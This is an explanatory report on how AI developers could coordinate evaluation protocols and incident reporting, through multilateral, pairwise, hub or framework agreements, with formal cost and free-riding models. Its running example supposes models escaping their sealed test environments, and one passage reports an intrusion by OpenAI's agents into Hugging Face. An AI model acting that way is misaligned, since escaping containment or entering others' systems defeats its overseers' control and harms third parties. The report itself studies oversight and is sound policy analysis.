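# One Shared Agreement or Many Pairwise Ones: How AI Developers Could Coordinate on Evaluation and Incident Reporting

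## What developers would share, and the forms an agreement can take

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and models sometimes cause harm or come close to it. What one company learns from these tests and incidents is often useful to its competitors, who build similar systems by similar methods. Coordination on evaluation and incident reporting means agreeing on how to run the tests and whom to tell when something goes wrong. Developers can do this through a single agreement that binds them all (a multilateral, or multi-party, agreement), separate agreements between pairs of companies (bilateral, or pairwise, agreements), or a combination. States face the same choice when they make treaties, and much of the theory comes from studying them.

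Suppose six developers learn that the newest models can escape the sealed computer environments in which their makers test them. Six is a realistic number, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six companies that have tried out an industry agreement on sharing safety information: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded non-profit through which large developers exchange such information. Each of the six wants to know how its rivals' models do on the same test, and wants early warning if one escapes. They could all sign one agreement, or each could settle terms with each of the others, which would take up to fifteen agreements because six companies make fifteen pairs.

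### The test agreed beforehand and the notice sent afterwards

An evaluation protocol is an agreed procedure for testing a model, including what the tester reports and to whom. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) divides it into risk classification, test conditions and presentation of results. In the example, the six would have to settle which tools the model gets, how many attempts it gets, whether its safeguards are on or off, and what counts as an escape. Whether the companies can compare their results depends on these details. A model that fails in ten attempts may succeed in a thousand, so two companies that allow different numbers of attempts learn little from each other's scores. The parties agree on the protocol in advance and have to revise it as models change.

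An incident report is a formal notice that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* suggests common fields for it: a description of the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. Its own definition includes both events that caused harm and near misses that could have. Under that definition, it is an incident if a model leaves its test environment, even if it affects nothing outside. The developer would not have to report this under a narrower definition that excluded it.

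The FMF distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response, two things people often confuse with it. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of findings and warnings, which needs no triggering event. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected developer's own staff. The table adds the evaluation protocol to the FMF's comparison.

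| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation protocol | Before the event; parties apply it to each new model | Whatever the parties agree | Comparable test results |
| Information sharing | Ongoing | Many-way | Collective learning and prevention |
| Incident report | After the event, within a set period | One-way, typically from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
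| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

The practical reason for keeping these apart is candour. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) expects companies to say less in a sharing forum if mentioning a problem there triggers a legal duty to report it. It would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary channels. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, instead recommends expanding mandatory reporting to near misses. The FMF speaks for companies that would have to file the reports, so its preference warrants some caution, but the worry about candour is real.

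Definitions also differ on who should receive a report. The FMF's definition names a government body as the recipient. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report incidents to government and to one another, but share details of how they train their models with government alone. The wider definition, which includes reporting between developers, matters here because if companies reported only to a public authority, they would all deal with the same recipient and there would be little to choose between one shared agreement and many pairwise ones.

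### Four forms

In a full web of pairs, every developer has its own agreement with every other. Developer A lets B run an escape test on A's model, and B lets A do the same. A insists on stricter confidentiality with C, a close competitor, than with D. If A's model escapes, A must notify five companies under five sets of terms, and C may have no right to pass on what A told it.

A hub is a single body that every party contracts with or reports to. For example, each of the six developers might sign with an independent testing institute, which runs the same test on all six models. If A's model escapes, A sends the institute one notice, and the institute removes A's name and forwards the rest of the notice to the other five. If the institute is slow or leaks information, all six developers suffer.

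In a multi-party agreement, all six developers sign one text that sets a common test and requires each to notify the others within, say, three days. FMF members signed an agreement of this kind in March 2025, though it covers information sharing and not formal reports.

A framework agreement lies between these. The six sign a common text that fixes the test and the form of the notice, but the text takes effect between two companies only when both choose to activate it. A and B might do so the same day. F, which doubts A's security, might wait a year to activate it with A, without delaying anyone else.

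A full web among *n* parties has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Each party has *n* − 1 possible partners, and multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the product is halved.

| Form | 6 parties | 12 parties | What a newcomer adds to a group of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full web of pairs | 15 | 66 | 6 agreements |
| Hub outside the group | 6 | 12 | 1 contract |
| One multi-party agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 accession, if the text allows it |
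| Framework agreement | 1 text, up to 15 activations | 1 text, up to 66 activations | 1 signature, up to 6 activations |

If one of the six serves as the hub itself, the hub needs five contracts instead of six.

The number of agreements only partly determines what they cost. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (Thompson and Verdier) points out that 100 countries would need 4,950 pairwise negotiations, and assumes that one negotiation among all 100 would cost far less. Its model assumes, plausibly, that a negotiation becomes more expensive as parties join, but more slowly than the number of pairs grows. The argument is weaker for six companies, which would need only fifteen pairwise negotiations and could reduce the work by copying a template from pair to pair. When a test becomes outdated, the companies may have to amend all fifteen pairwise agreements. A shared agreement would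 need only one amendment, but all six companies might have to consent to it.

In *Multilateralism* (1992), the political scientist Ruggie argues that an arrangement is multilateral when general rules apply to all members regardless of who they are. He objects to defining the term as cooperation among three or more states. His counterexample is the trade system of Nazi Germany, which had many members but consisted of bilateral deals with Berlin on terms that differed by partner and product. It could have covered the globe without becoming multilateral in his sense. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, countries often bargained over tariffs in pairs but then extended each reduction to every other member. A hub for AI developers could follow either model. If the testing institute gives every company the same test, the hub works much like a multi-party agreement. If the institute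 negotiates a lenient test with its largest client, the hub is closer to the German system.

Ruggie also says that pairwise deals rest on specific reciprocity, in which each side weighs what it gives a partner against what it gets back from that partner. Members of successful multilateral arrangements instead expect benefits to balance roughly over time and across the group. A company with a small testing team has little to offer OpenAI in a direct exchange, but it might still be worth including in a common system because its models can fail too.

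### Costs, and reasons for staying out

Transaction costs are what the parties spend to draft, negotiate, monitor, enforce and renegotiate an agreement. For competitors, a good part of this spending is legal. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter issue of October 2026, mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaching antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Lawyers who have read that complaint will want to review any agreement on common testing before a company signs it, and in a full web of pairwise agreements they have up to fifteen to review.

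Compliance cost is the burden on a party of doing what the agreement requires. In the example, this includes engineers' time, computing power, perhaps a later release, and the embarrassment of reporting a failure. The burden depends mainly on what the agreement requires, but its form can also matter. A developer that has signed five different protocols with five partners may have to test the same model five times.

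Compliance costs also differ between companies, which makes a uniform agreement expensive. Suppose a founding company offers free testing help to bring in five others. Four would join for help worth $2 million each, but the fifth holds out for $10 million. If all five must get the same terms, the founder pays $50 million, while tailored deals would cost it $18 million. Thompson and Verdier call the excess, here $32 million, the member surplus. Pairwise agreements avoid it but require more negotiations.

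Two different problems can keep developers from agreeing even when all of them would gain. One is free-riding, which means taking the benefit of others' contributions without contributing. A free-riding company reads the others' incident reports and fixes its own models but doesn't report its own failures, and it prefers to stay out of the agreement whatever the others do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a version of this problem in safety spending. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but most of the loss would fall on its competitors, so each developer has reason to spend too little on care.

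In a coordination failure, everyone ends up worse off than they could be because nobody can rely on the others to act. Here, each company would willingly report if it knew that its rivals would. Kolt and colleagues list this as an obstacle to their scheme, since developers may hesitate to take on business risk without assurance that competitors will do the same. Assurance may be enough to solve this problem, and they suggest that developers commit collectively in advance and pay a deposit, which is refunded in stages as they take part in good faith. A promise does little to stop a determined free-rider unless the free-rider loses something by breaking it. If no court or regulator enforces an agreement, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it without outside compulsion.

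How bad free-riding gets depends on whether the parties can exclude outsiders. People can use a public good, such as street lighting, without using it up, and nobody can exclude them from it. A club good, such as a subscription database, isn't used up either, but members can exclude outsiders. An incident report on a public website is a public good. Kolt and colleagues would make it a club good through a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. This rule can keep outsiders from getting the information but not from benefiting from the resulting safety. If the reports prevent a disaster that would have discredited the whole industry, companies that stayed outside benefit too.

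### Who signs with whom, and the main proposals

Agreements of this sort exist at three levels: between developers, between developers and governments, and between governments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models in 2025. Some developers have promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a memorandum in which the British and American AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, agreed to build a common approach to testing. It also cites the wider network of such institutes, which first met in November 2024. Agreements at one level can affect another. For example, if two governments settle on one test, a developer that deals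 with both has one fewer protocol to follow.

Proposals for what to do next differ mostly in where they would start. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants one standards body for the industry with US government backing. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the three companies are planning an independent one, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejects such coordination and would have each company answer for its own products. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) considers global coordination unrealistic under present mistrust and would begin with bilateral agreements, consortia of laboratories or pilots in single sectors. In The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, Singapore's prime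 minister, Lawrence Wong, suggests that like-minded countries and other parties agree on common incident categories and try out a reporting scheme before anyone considers a wider framework. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats bilateral deals as an efficient part of a multilateral regime, and on his account this combination is how the superpowers could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. GovAI emphasizes public authorities that compel reports, require independent investigation of serious cases and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

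### What "cheaper" and "more effective" would have to mean

Showing that one form of agreement is cheaper than another would require adding up all parties' transaction and compliance costs over the same period, including the costs of later revisions. Companies could record staff hours, legal fees, repeated tests, and the number of days between discovering a risk and signing an agreement. The agreements compared must also have the same content, since one that requires nothing will always be cheap. The total can also hide who pays. Blum (2008) notes in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law* that "cost" and "benefit" raise the question "for whom?" Fifteen pairwise agreements may suit a company with a large legal department but shut out a company with a small one.

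The number of treaties of each form can't replace such a calculation, because it doesn't show which form governs more of the dealings between states or how much effort each takes. Blum reports that the United Nations' treaty register held about 50,000 bilateral treaties and some 3,500 multilateral ones open to all states, and thinks the true number of bilateral treaties may be three times higher. But a single treaty among 100 states covers 4,950 pairs of states.

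*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the value of shared evaluation and reporting depends on participation, implementation, and whether the arrangement covers the actors and activities that matter to the hazard. An agreement with many signatories can still leave out important actors. More than thirty governments have endorsed the September 2026 call for common standards and shared reporting of serious AI incidents, but The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* points out that the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, have not. Reporting rules can also leave out important activities. California officials said that the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports.

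An evaluation protocol could be measured by the share of new frontier models that undergo the common test before release and by how often a result changes what the developer does. Incident reporting could be measured by the share of qualifying incidents that reach the other developers, the hours until the last of them hears, and, most importantly, whether the same failure happens again elsewhere. The number of reports is a bad measure because a loose definition of "incident" produces many trivial reports. The share of incidents reported is better, but it requires an estimate of unreported incidents, which only someone able to look inside the companies can make.

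## Formal models of cost: one contract or many

Thompson and Verdier mathematically model the trade-off between member surplus and transaction costs. The parties in their model are states, but the mathematics would be the same for companies.

### The founder's offers

The model has one founder and several potential members. Each member does something that benefits itself and harms all the others, such as polluting or overfishing. For an AI developer, this might be releasing models after little testing. Left alone, members do too much of it because each ignores the harm to the others. The founder places a fixed value on each member's cutting back to the level that is best for the group, and is willing to pay for that.

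The founder first makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. The members then accept or refuse at the same time, without being able to coordinate. A member accepts if the offer covers its compliance cost. The founder could offer money or technical help, or it could penalise refusal, since a sanction can count as a negative price in the model.

Every contract costs the same fixed amount, *T*, to conclude and maintain, whether one member signs it or fifty. The founder can write one uniform contract, separate contracts, or both, and can leave some members out. A separate contract pays a member what that member requires. A uniform contract has to satisfy the most reluctant member that signs it, so the other signatories receive more than they require, and this excess is the member surplus.

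The founder's best offer depends on how the members rank by compliance cost. Those with the lowest costs share the uniform contract, those with higher costs get contracts of their own, and those with the highest may get nothing. If *k* members already share the uniform contract and the next one needs *d* more than they are getting, including it means raising the offer for everyone, which gives the other *k* members a total of *k* × *d* that they didn't need. A separate contract costs *T* instead, so the founder writes one when *T* is smaller than *k* × *d*. If even the cheaper option costs more than the member is worth, the founder leaves that member out.

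In Thompson and Verdier's equations, the founder pays for each unit of restraint at a rate equal to the harm it prevents to all the other members combined. The member surplus then depends on the product of how unevenly compliance costs are spread and how much harm members do to one another. If either is close to zero, so is the surplus. Both are probably high among AI developers. A company with a large testing staff can adopt a new protocol much more cheaply than one without, and a serious accident at one company could bring regulation or public anger on them all.

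The model yields four predictions:

1. If only transaction costs are high, the founder uses a multilateral agreement.
2. If only the member surplus is high, it uses bilateral agreements.
3. If both are high, it combines the two.
4. Exclusion is greatest when both are high, and more moderate when only one is.

The last prediction follows because the members who need their own contracts are also the most expensive to win over, and costly contracts add to that expense. If both costs are low, the model makes no prediction. Thompson and Verdier illustrate its predictions with the regimes for foreign investment, human rights, climate and trade, but they rate the costs in each case themselves, so the cases show that the model is plausible but don't really test it.

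The uniform part of a mixed arrangement will therefore probably require little. Stricter uniform terms would mean compensating every member more, so it costs less to get demanding commitments through additional deals with particular members. For instance, six AI developers might sign a short common text on when to warn one another, while those with enough staff make separate deals to open their unreleased models to outside testers.

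### A worked example

The numbers are invented for illustration. A founding developer wants five others to adopt its test for whether a model can escape a sealed environment. Their compliance costs, in millions of dollars, are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10. The table shows the total the founder would pay to get all five to adopt the test, first with cheap contracts and then with expensive ones. In the last row, every company has the same compliance cost.

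| Compliance costs | Cost per contract | One uniform contract | Five separate contracts | Uniform contract for four, separate contract for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 10 | 2 | 52 | 30 | 26 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 10 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 42 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 17 | 25 | 19 |

In the first row, the uniform contract costs 52, because each of the five companies receives 10 and the contract itself costs 2. Separate contracts cost 30, of which 20 covers compliance and 10 covers concluding the contracts. The mixed arrangement is cheapest at 26. The first four companies receive 3 each under one contract, for a total of 14 including the contract, and the fifth costs 12. Compared with separate contracts, the two most easily persuaded companies receive a total of 2 more than they need, but using three fewer contracts saves 6.

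When contracts cost 10 each, separate contracts become the worst choice, and the mix is still far cheaper than uniform terms. But if each member is worth 15 to the founder, the fifth company is worth including only in the first case, where it costs 12, and not in the second, where it costs 20. The founder would then settle for a uniform contract with the other four, at a cost of 22. So high costs of both kinds produce a mixture only if some members are reluctant enough to need their own contracts but valuable enough to be worth the expense.

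In the last row, all five companies need the same payment, so there is no member surplus for separate contracts to save. The uniform contract costs less, at 17 compared with 25.

### The founder's bill and everyone's bill

These totals are what the founder pays. The combined cost to all parties excludes the member surplus, because whatever the founder overpays, the members receive. In the first row of the table, compliance costs 20 under every form. Adding the cost of the contracts gives 22 for the uniform agreement, 24 for the mix and 30 for separate contracts. By this measure, a single contract is always cheapest as long as everyone joins. Thompson and Verdier describe multilateralism as wasteful in incentives, but in money terms the overpayment is a loss only to the founder.

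The surplus still affects who takes part, because the founder decides whom to include. In the second row, adding the fifth company to a uniform contract for the other four would add only 10 in compliance costs and 15 in value. But the founder would have to pay 60 instead of 22, so it leaves the company out, and the group forgoes a net gain of 5.

The surplus is also a real loss when the parties offer something other than money. Competitors who want a reluctant company to join a shared protocol are more likely to offer it an easier test than a payment. Under uniform terms, every company then gets the easier test, including those that would have accepted the harder one. Separate terms would keep the harder test for companies willing to take it, so the case for them is stronger than the money example suggests.

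### One contract per member, or one per pair

Thompson and Verdier count 4,950 pairs among 100 states, which is the number of contracts in a full web. In their model, however, a founder signs one contract with each member, so the contracts form a hub around the founder. If one of the 100 states is the founder, tailoring takes 99 contracts. Replacing them with a single treaty saves 98 contracts, whereas replacing a full web would save 4,949.

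The gap is smaller for six developers, but it still affects whether a uniform agreement is cheaper. A uniform agreement replaces five contracts if the founder would otherwise contract separately with each member (a hub), or fifteen if every pair of developers would have its own contract (a full web), so it saves four or fourteen contracts. In the example with unequal compliance costs, the uniform agreement gives away a surplus of 30. Compared with a hub, it saves enough to cover that loss only if each contract costs more than 7.5. Compared with a full web, it does so if each contract costs more than about 2.14, assuming the web's ten extra contracts need no further payments to members. At a contract cost of 5, the uniform agreement would be cheaper than a web but more expensive than a hub.

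The right comparison depends on the purpose of the agreement. In the model, each member only has to promise the founder that it will cut back, because everyone benefits from that restraint without signing further agreements. Common testing could work the same way if each developer promises the founder that it will run the test. If developers want to test one another's models, each pair needs its own agreement, unless they let one body test for everyone.

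*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) notes that cooperation in a large group can sometimes be broken into dealings between pairs, but that some problems resist this for technical reasons and others need joint action by all. Warnings about a newly discovered flaw seem to need everyone's participation, since a single missing link in a web of pairwise contracts leaves one company uninformed. But even these warnings don't require a web, because each member's contract with the founder can oblige it to warn every other member, or the founder can pass warnings on. For most of what developers would share, then, the realistic alternative to a multi-party agreement is a hub, and using one text instead would save a few contracts.

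### When companies hide their costs

To tailor contracts, the founder must know what each member needs. Companies know their own compliance costs much better than outsiders do, and each has reason to exaggerate them. If all five companies in the example claim to need 10, separate contracts cost the founder 60, including 2 for each contract, compared with 52 for uniform terms. The mixed arrangement also fails, because the four companies that need less will all ask for the generous separate deal.

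Thompson and Verdier conclude that a founder in this position should make every company the same offer instead of tailoring offers. An offer of 3 attracts four of the five companies, for a total cost of 14. Nobody gains by lying, since the offer doesn't depend on what anyone claims. If each member is worth 15, the founder's net gain is 46, compared with 49 if it had known everyone's costs. But the company that stays out is the one that finds the test hardest to adopt, and it could well be the one that most needs testing.

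The argument is informal, and Thompson and Verdier conjecture that members will exaggerate. A founder of an AI agreement could also learn more about companies' costs by asking to see their staffing and computing budgets, or by paying for one trial run of the test at each company and measuring what it costs. These checks would add to the cost of each separate contract.

A reluctant party can hold out to try to prove that it isn't bluffing. Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, studies two districts or countries that bargain without knowing how much the other values an agreement. He finds that tailored terms and side payments can make the agreement fit local conditions better, but also create conflict and therefore delay. The parties sometimes do better by agreeing to use only uniform terms.

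In his doctoral thesis, *Organizing Cooperation*, Harstad (2003) works through the same question. Two regions have to share a task, such as cleaning up pollution, and each may be eager or reluctant. They take turns making offers and can wait as long as they like before making one. An eager region loses more by waiting, so a reluctant region can show that it is reluctant by waiting longer than an eager one would find worthwhile. The other side then accepts a larger share of the work.

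To apply his equations to a simple case, suppose a joint project costs 1 in total and benefits both companies equally wherever they do the work. The finished project is worth 0.9 to an eager company and 0.7 to a reluctant one. Under uniform terms, each pays 0.5 and they agree at once. Under tailored terms, a reluctant company facing an eager one pays only 0.4. This tempts an eager company to pretend to be reluctant, since paying 0.4 would raise its gain from 0.4 to 0.5. To rule out this bluff, a reluctant company has to wait until the agreement has lost a fifth of its value, which reduces the bluffer's gain to 0.4. Two reluctant companies wait until it has lost two fifths. If each company is equally likely to be eager or reluctant, their average joint gain is 0.5 with tailored terms and 0.6 with uniform ones.

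The example favours uniform terms because it doesn't matter who does the work, so tailoring only changes how the cost is divided. Harstad finds that tailoring is more likely to be worth the delay when much of the benefit stays with whoever does the work, when the parties differ a lot, and when the agreement is very valuable. Incident reports fit the case for uniformity fairly well, since a report mostly helps companies other than the one that files it. An evaluation protocol fits it less well, because a company that tests its own model is the first to learn about that model, and because it makes sense for companies with more dangerous models to test more.

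This result doesn't fully carry over to the founder's problem. Harstad has only two parties, so he compares uniform with tailored terms rather than one contract with many. He also assumes that both parties gain from a uniform agreement without being paid to join. Under that assumption, he finds that if terms must be uniform, banning side payments is always better, because the parties would otherwise haggle over money too. In Thompson and Verdier's model, members join only if the founder pays them. Harstad acknowledges that the case for uniform terms is weaker if some party would lose by them. The case for a common protocol therefore depends largely on whether the most reluctant developer would gain from it on equal terms or would need something extra to accept it.

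In Harstad's model, the parties must commit to uniform terms before they know whether they will be eager or reluctant, because a party that knows it is reluctant has a reason to demand special terms. Developers would therefore find it easier to agree on equal reporting duties before an incident than after it, when one of them already has something embarrassing to report.

### Where the assumptions matter

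An AI agreement has no obvious founder. The model allows for several founders but treats them as a single player, which leaves out any disagreement between them. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would have three competing founders, and settling terms among them may be harder than recruiting the rest. Thompson and Verdier's *Multi-Lateralisms* (2010), an earlier version of the paper, points out that states must agree on a negotiating format before they can write the rules, but in the model the founder chooses the format.

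Signing is also binding in the model, so members that accept the payment never cheat afterward. Thompson and Verdier attribute this compliance to reputation or costly signals, which they don't model. Among developers, compliance would require monitoring, and the cost of monitoring belongs in *T*. A shared inspector could keep that cost down by using the same staff and methods for every company.

A more awkward assumption is that the founder can't make one company's contract depend on whether others sign. Thompson and Verdier acknowledge that most multilateral treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have joined, but they leave this feature out of their model because they don't consider it feasible for arrangements that rely on bilateral treaties. The omission probably makes multi-party agreements look worse than they are. Suppose a developer would report its incidents only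 if four competitors did too. It could sign a multi-party agreement with a threshold of five signatures without risking having to report alone, whereas the model's founder would have to pay it to take that risk. Companies could perhaps write similar conditions into separate contracts, but each contract would have to refer to the others and someone would have to check who had signed, which would make the contracts a lot like one agreement.

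The comparison of costs depends most on the assumption that a contract costs the same however many parties it has. Thompson and Verdier say this simplification doesn't affect their substantive conclusions, since costs rise more slowly than the number of pairs. That is a reasonable defence if the alternative is a separate contract between every pair of members, but it is weaker for their own model, where the number of separate contracts rises only linearly with the number of members.

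Trade negotiations give some idea of how much longer talks might take as more parties join. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), examined 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The talks took 28 months on average, and they took longer when more countries took part or when the countries were from different regions. Their estimate implies that, other things being equal, talks among six parties are about half as likely to finish in any given month as talks between two.

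In the example, if six-party talks last twice as long as two-party talks and each party spends the same effort per month, they take as much effort as six separate two-party talks. A founder with five members needs only five. With all compliance costs at 3 and a two-party contract at 2, the uniform agreement would then cost 27 instead of 17, slightly more than separate contracts at 25 but far less than a full web at 45. These figures are rough, since time is only a proxy for cost and AI companies may negotiate differently from trade ministries. But they show that a multi-party agreement may save nothing on negotiation compared with a hub.

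The global trade rounds support the same conclusion, though less clearly. According to Moser and Rose, the first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months. They warn against generalising from so few rounds. The number of participants also can't be the whole explanation for the difference in length, because the Dillon Round of the early 1960s took 22 months with only 26 participants.

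Separate contracts also take less work when the parties can reuse a text. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared several hundred trade agreements and found that most took the great majority of their wording from earlier ones. Canada's agreement with Peru contains annexes labeled as Colombia's schedule, apparently left over from a deal Canada was negotiating at the same time. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) quotes the abstract of a later version of the study, which counts at least a hundred agreements that took 80 percent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty. Copying was most common among governments with little capacity and among powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules. A small AI company might likewise be glad to sign a larger rival's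 standard contract, but it would also be accepting the rival's idea of a good test.

But drafting is only part of the work of reaching an agreement. Allee and Elsig note that trade talks routinely take three to five years despite the copying. The United States had signed many trade agreements before it negotiated one with Panama, and that still took more than three years. A template supplies most of the text, but the parties still have to negotiate the rest, which for AI developers would probably be the clauses about who sees the results, how soon, and what happens if a model fails.

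Larger negotiations are slow partly because each party can usually block the result. Uniform terms prevent delay in Harstad's main model, but that model allows only one uniform agreement, an equal split. Real negotiators have to choose among many sets of uniform terms, so a reluctant company can hold out for an easier test for everyone. Harstad recognises that parties might disagree about how much to do even when all must do the same, though he expects less conflict than with tailored terms.

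The veto also causes problems when the parties revise an agreement, which they would often have to do with a test for fast-changing AI models. In another chapter of the thesis, Harstad models groups that vote on a common project after each member has decided how much to prepare for it. Under a rule close to unanimity, members that have prepared well gain most from the project and have to compensate those that haven't, so everyone prepares too little. If a small majority can decide, members may prepare too much because they fear being in a minority that others can exploit. Developers could avoid some of these problems by letting a large majority update the test, but the companies most likely to be outvoted might then refuse to sign.

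## Formal models of free-riding and coordination failure

Thompson and Verdier's model assumes that members keep every promise they sign. That assumption matters more for incident reporting than for a common test, because companies mostly have no reason to abandon a test once they have settled on it, but they have a reason to break a reporting duty every time something embarrassing happens.

### Settling on a test

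Suppose developers A and B each have their own test suite. Each developer gains 1 from running its own suite, because its staff already know how to use it, and 2 from being able to compare results with the other developer. Each picks a suite without knowing the other's choice. A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

| | B runs A's suite | B runs B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| A runs A's suite | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
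| A runs B's suite | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game. Each company prefers its own suite, but both do better if they run the same suite than if each runs its own. A match is also self-enforcing. If both run A's suite, B's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it returned to its own.

Settling on one suite is the hard part. If the companies can't communicate and both reason the same way, the only equilibrium has each insisting on its own suite three times out of four. They then match only 37.5% of the time and get 1.5 each on average, less than the 2 that either would get from matching on the other's suite. A phone call, a coin toss or an outside body that names one suite could solve this.

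With six companies, pairwise talks may not be enough. Suppose the six have split into two camps of three, each with its own suite, and every match with another company is worth 2. A company that changes camps alone has three matches instead of two and gains at most 2. If two change together, each gains at most 4. If all three change, each gains 6, or 5 if it gives up its own suite. So if changing suites costs 4.5, no company will move alone or with one other, although all three in a camp would gain by moving together. One agreement among all six could get a whole camp to move, as could a standards body that all six follow. The companies could also avoid the problem by copying one template into all their pairwise agreements from the start.

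The game only covers the choice of test. Running the test properly is still costly, so a company might test carelessly or hide what it finds. The incentives for running a test and disclosing its results are the same as those for incident reporting.

### Reporting to one another

Suppose that in every period each company has one incident to report. A company that reports loses *c*, which includes the investigation and the embarrassment, and each company that receives the report gains *b*. Withholding the report avoids the loss of *c* whatever the others do, so if the companies met only once, none would report. This is a prisoner's dilemma when all of them would gain from everyone reporting.

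Repetition helps if the others notice who hasn't reported and expel that company. Let *d* be the weight a company gives to the next period relative to the current one, between 0 and 1. In a group of *n*, a company that reports receives *n* − 1 reports and writes one, so it gains (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* per period. Over all periods this adds up to ((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*). A company that withholds its report gets (*n* − 1)*b* once and nothing after that. Reporting is therefore worthwhile if

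((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ (*n* − 1)*b*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *c*/((*n* − 1)*b*).

For two companies that share only with each other, the condition is *d* ≥ *c*/*b*. The table uses invented values of *c* = 6 and *b* = 4.

| Companies | Value of reports received per period | Smallest *d* that sustains reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | None |
| 3 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.30 |
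| 12 | 44 | 0.14 |

An isolated pair would need a *d* of 1.5, which is impossible, since each company would give up 6 to gain 4. Six companies need only 0.3. If the others take two periods to notice an omission instead of one, the six need a *d* of about 0.55, because a company that withholds its own reports still gets two rounds of everyone else's.

They may also not notice at all. Suppose they notice an omission with probability *p*. A company that withholds one report saves *c* now and, with probability *p*, loses its membership from the next period on. It will report if

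*d* *p* ((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*.

With *d* at 0.5, 14*p* must be at least 6, so the group of six has to notice about 43% of omissions. That could be difficult for AI incidents. Outsiders may hear about a model that attacks another company's servers, but not about one that gets out of a test environment and does nothing visible. An auditor with access to internal logs and staff who feel free to speak up would each raise *p*.

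### What a web of pairs can do

An agreement among six companies should be compared with a full web of pairwise agreements, in which each company has five partners, rather than with an isolated pair. If most of the cost of a report is the investigation, a company can investigate once and send the same report to all five partners. Its cost is then 6 and its benefit is 20, as in the group. If it withholds the report, each partner notices and stops sending its own, so the web also needs a *d* of 0.3. In the simple version of the game, the group's only remaining advantage is the ability to punish jointly, which makes no difference when every partner sees the omission.

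Maggi's *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (1999) proves a similar result for tariffs. It compares two ways for three countries to enforce low tariffs. Under bilateral enforcement, only the injured country retaliates, while under multilateral enforcement, both of the violator's trading partners do. If the countries in every pair are equally strong, the two methods work equally well. When a country expects both partners to punish it, any cheating will target both at once, so joint punishment doubles the gain from cheating as well as the loss.

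Multilateral enforcement works better than pairwise enforcement when the pairs are unequal. In his model, each country imports mostly from one neighbour and exports mostly to the other, and the importer in a pair has less to lose from a trade war. In the extreme case, each country buys from only one neighbour and sells only to the other. No pair can then sustain any tariff cut on its own, because the exporter has no way to punish the importer, but the third country can.

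AI developers could be in a similar position if they learn different things from one another. Suppose A's incidents are useful only to B, B's only to C, and C's only to A, and a useful report is worth 12 to its recipient. No two of them can trade reports, because in every pair one company has nothing the other can use. In a three-way agreement, each loses 6 by reporting and gains 12 from the report it receives, and C stops reporting to A if A fails to report to B. This works if *d* is at least 0.5.

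Payments could partly replace the third company. B could pay A for each report, but each would then have to rely on the other to keep its side of the deal. A fee can keep both honest only if *d* is at least 0.71. Maggi finds the same pattern for tariffs, where payments between countries make bilateral enforcement more effective but can't fully replace multilateral enforcement.

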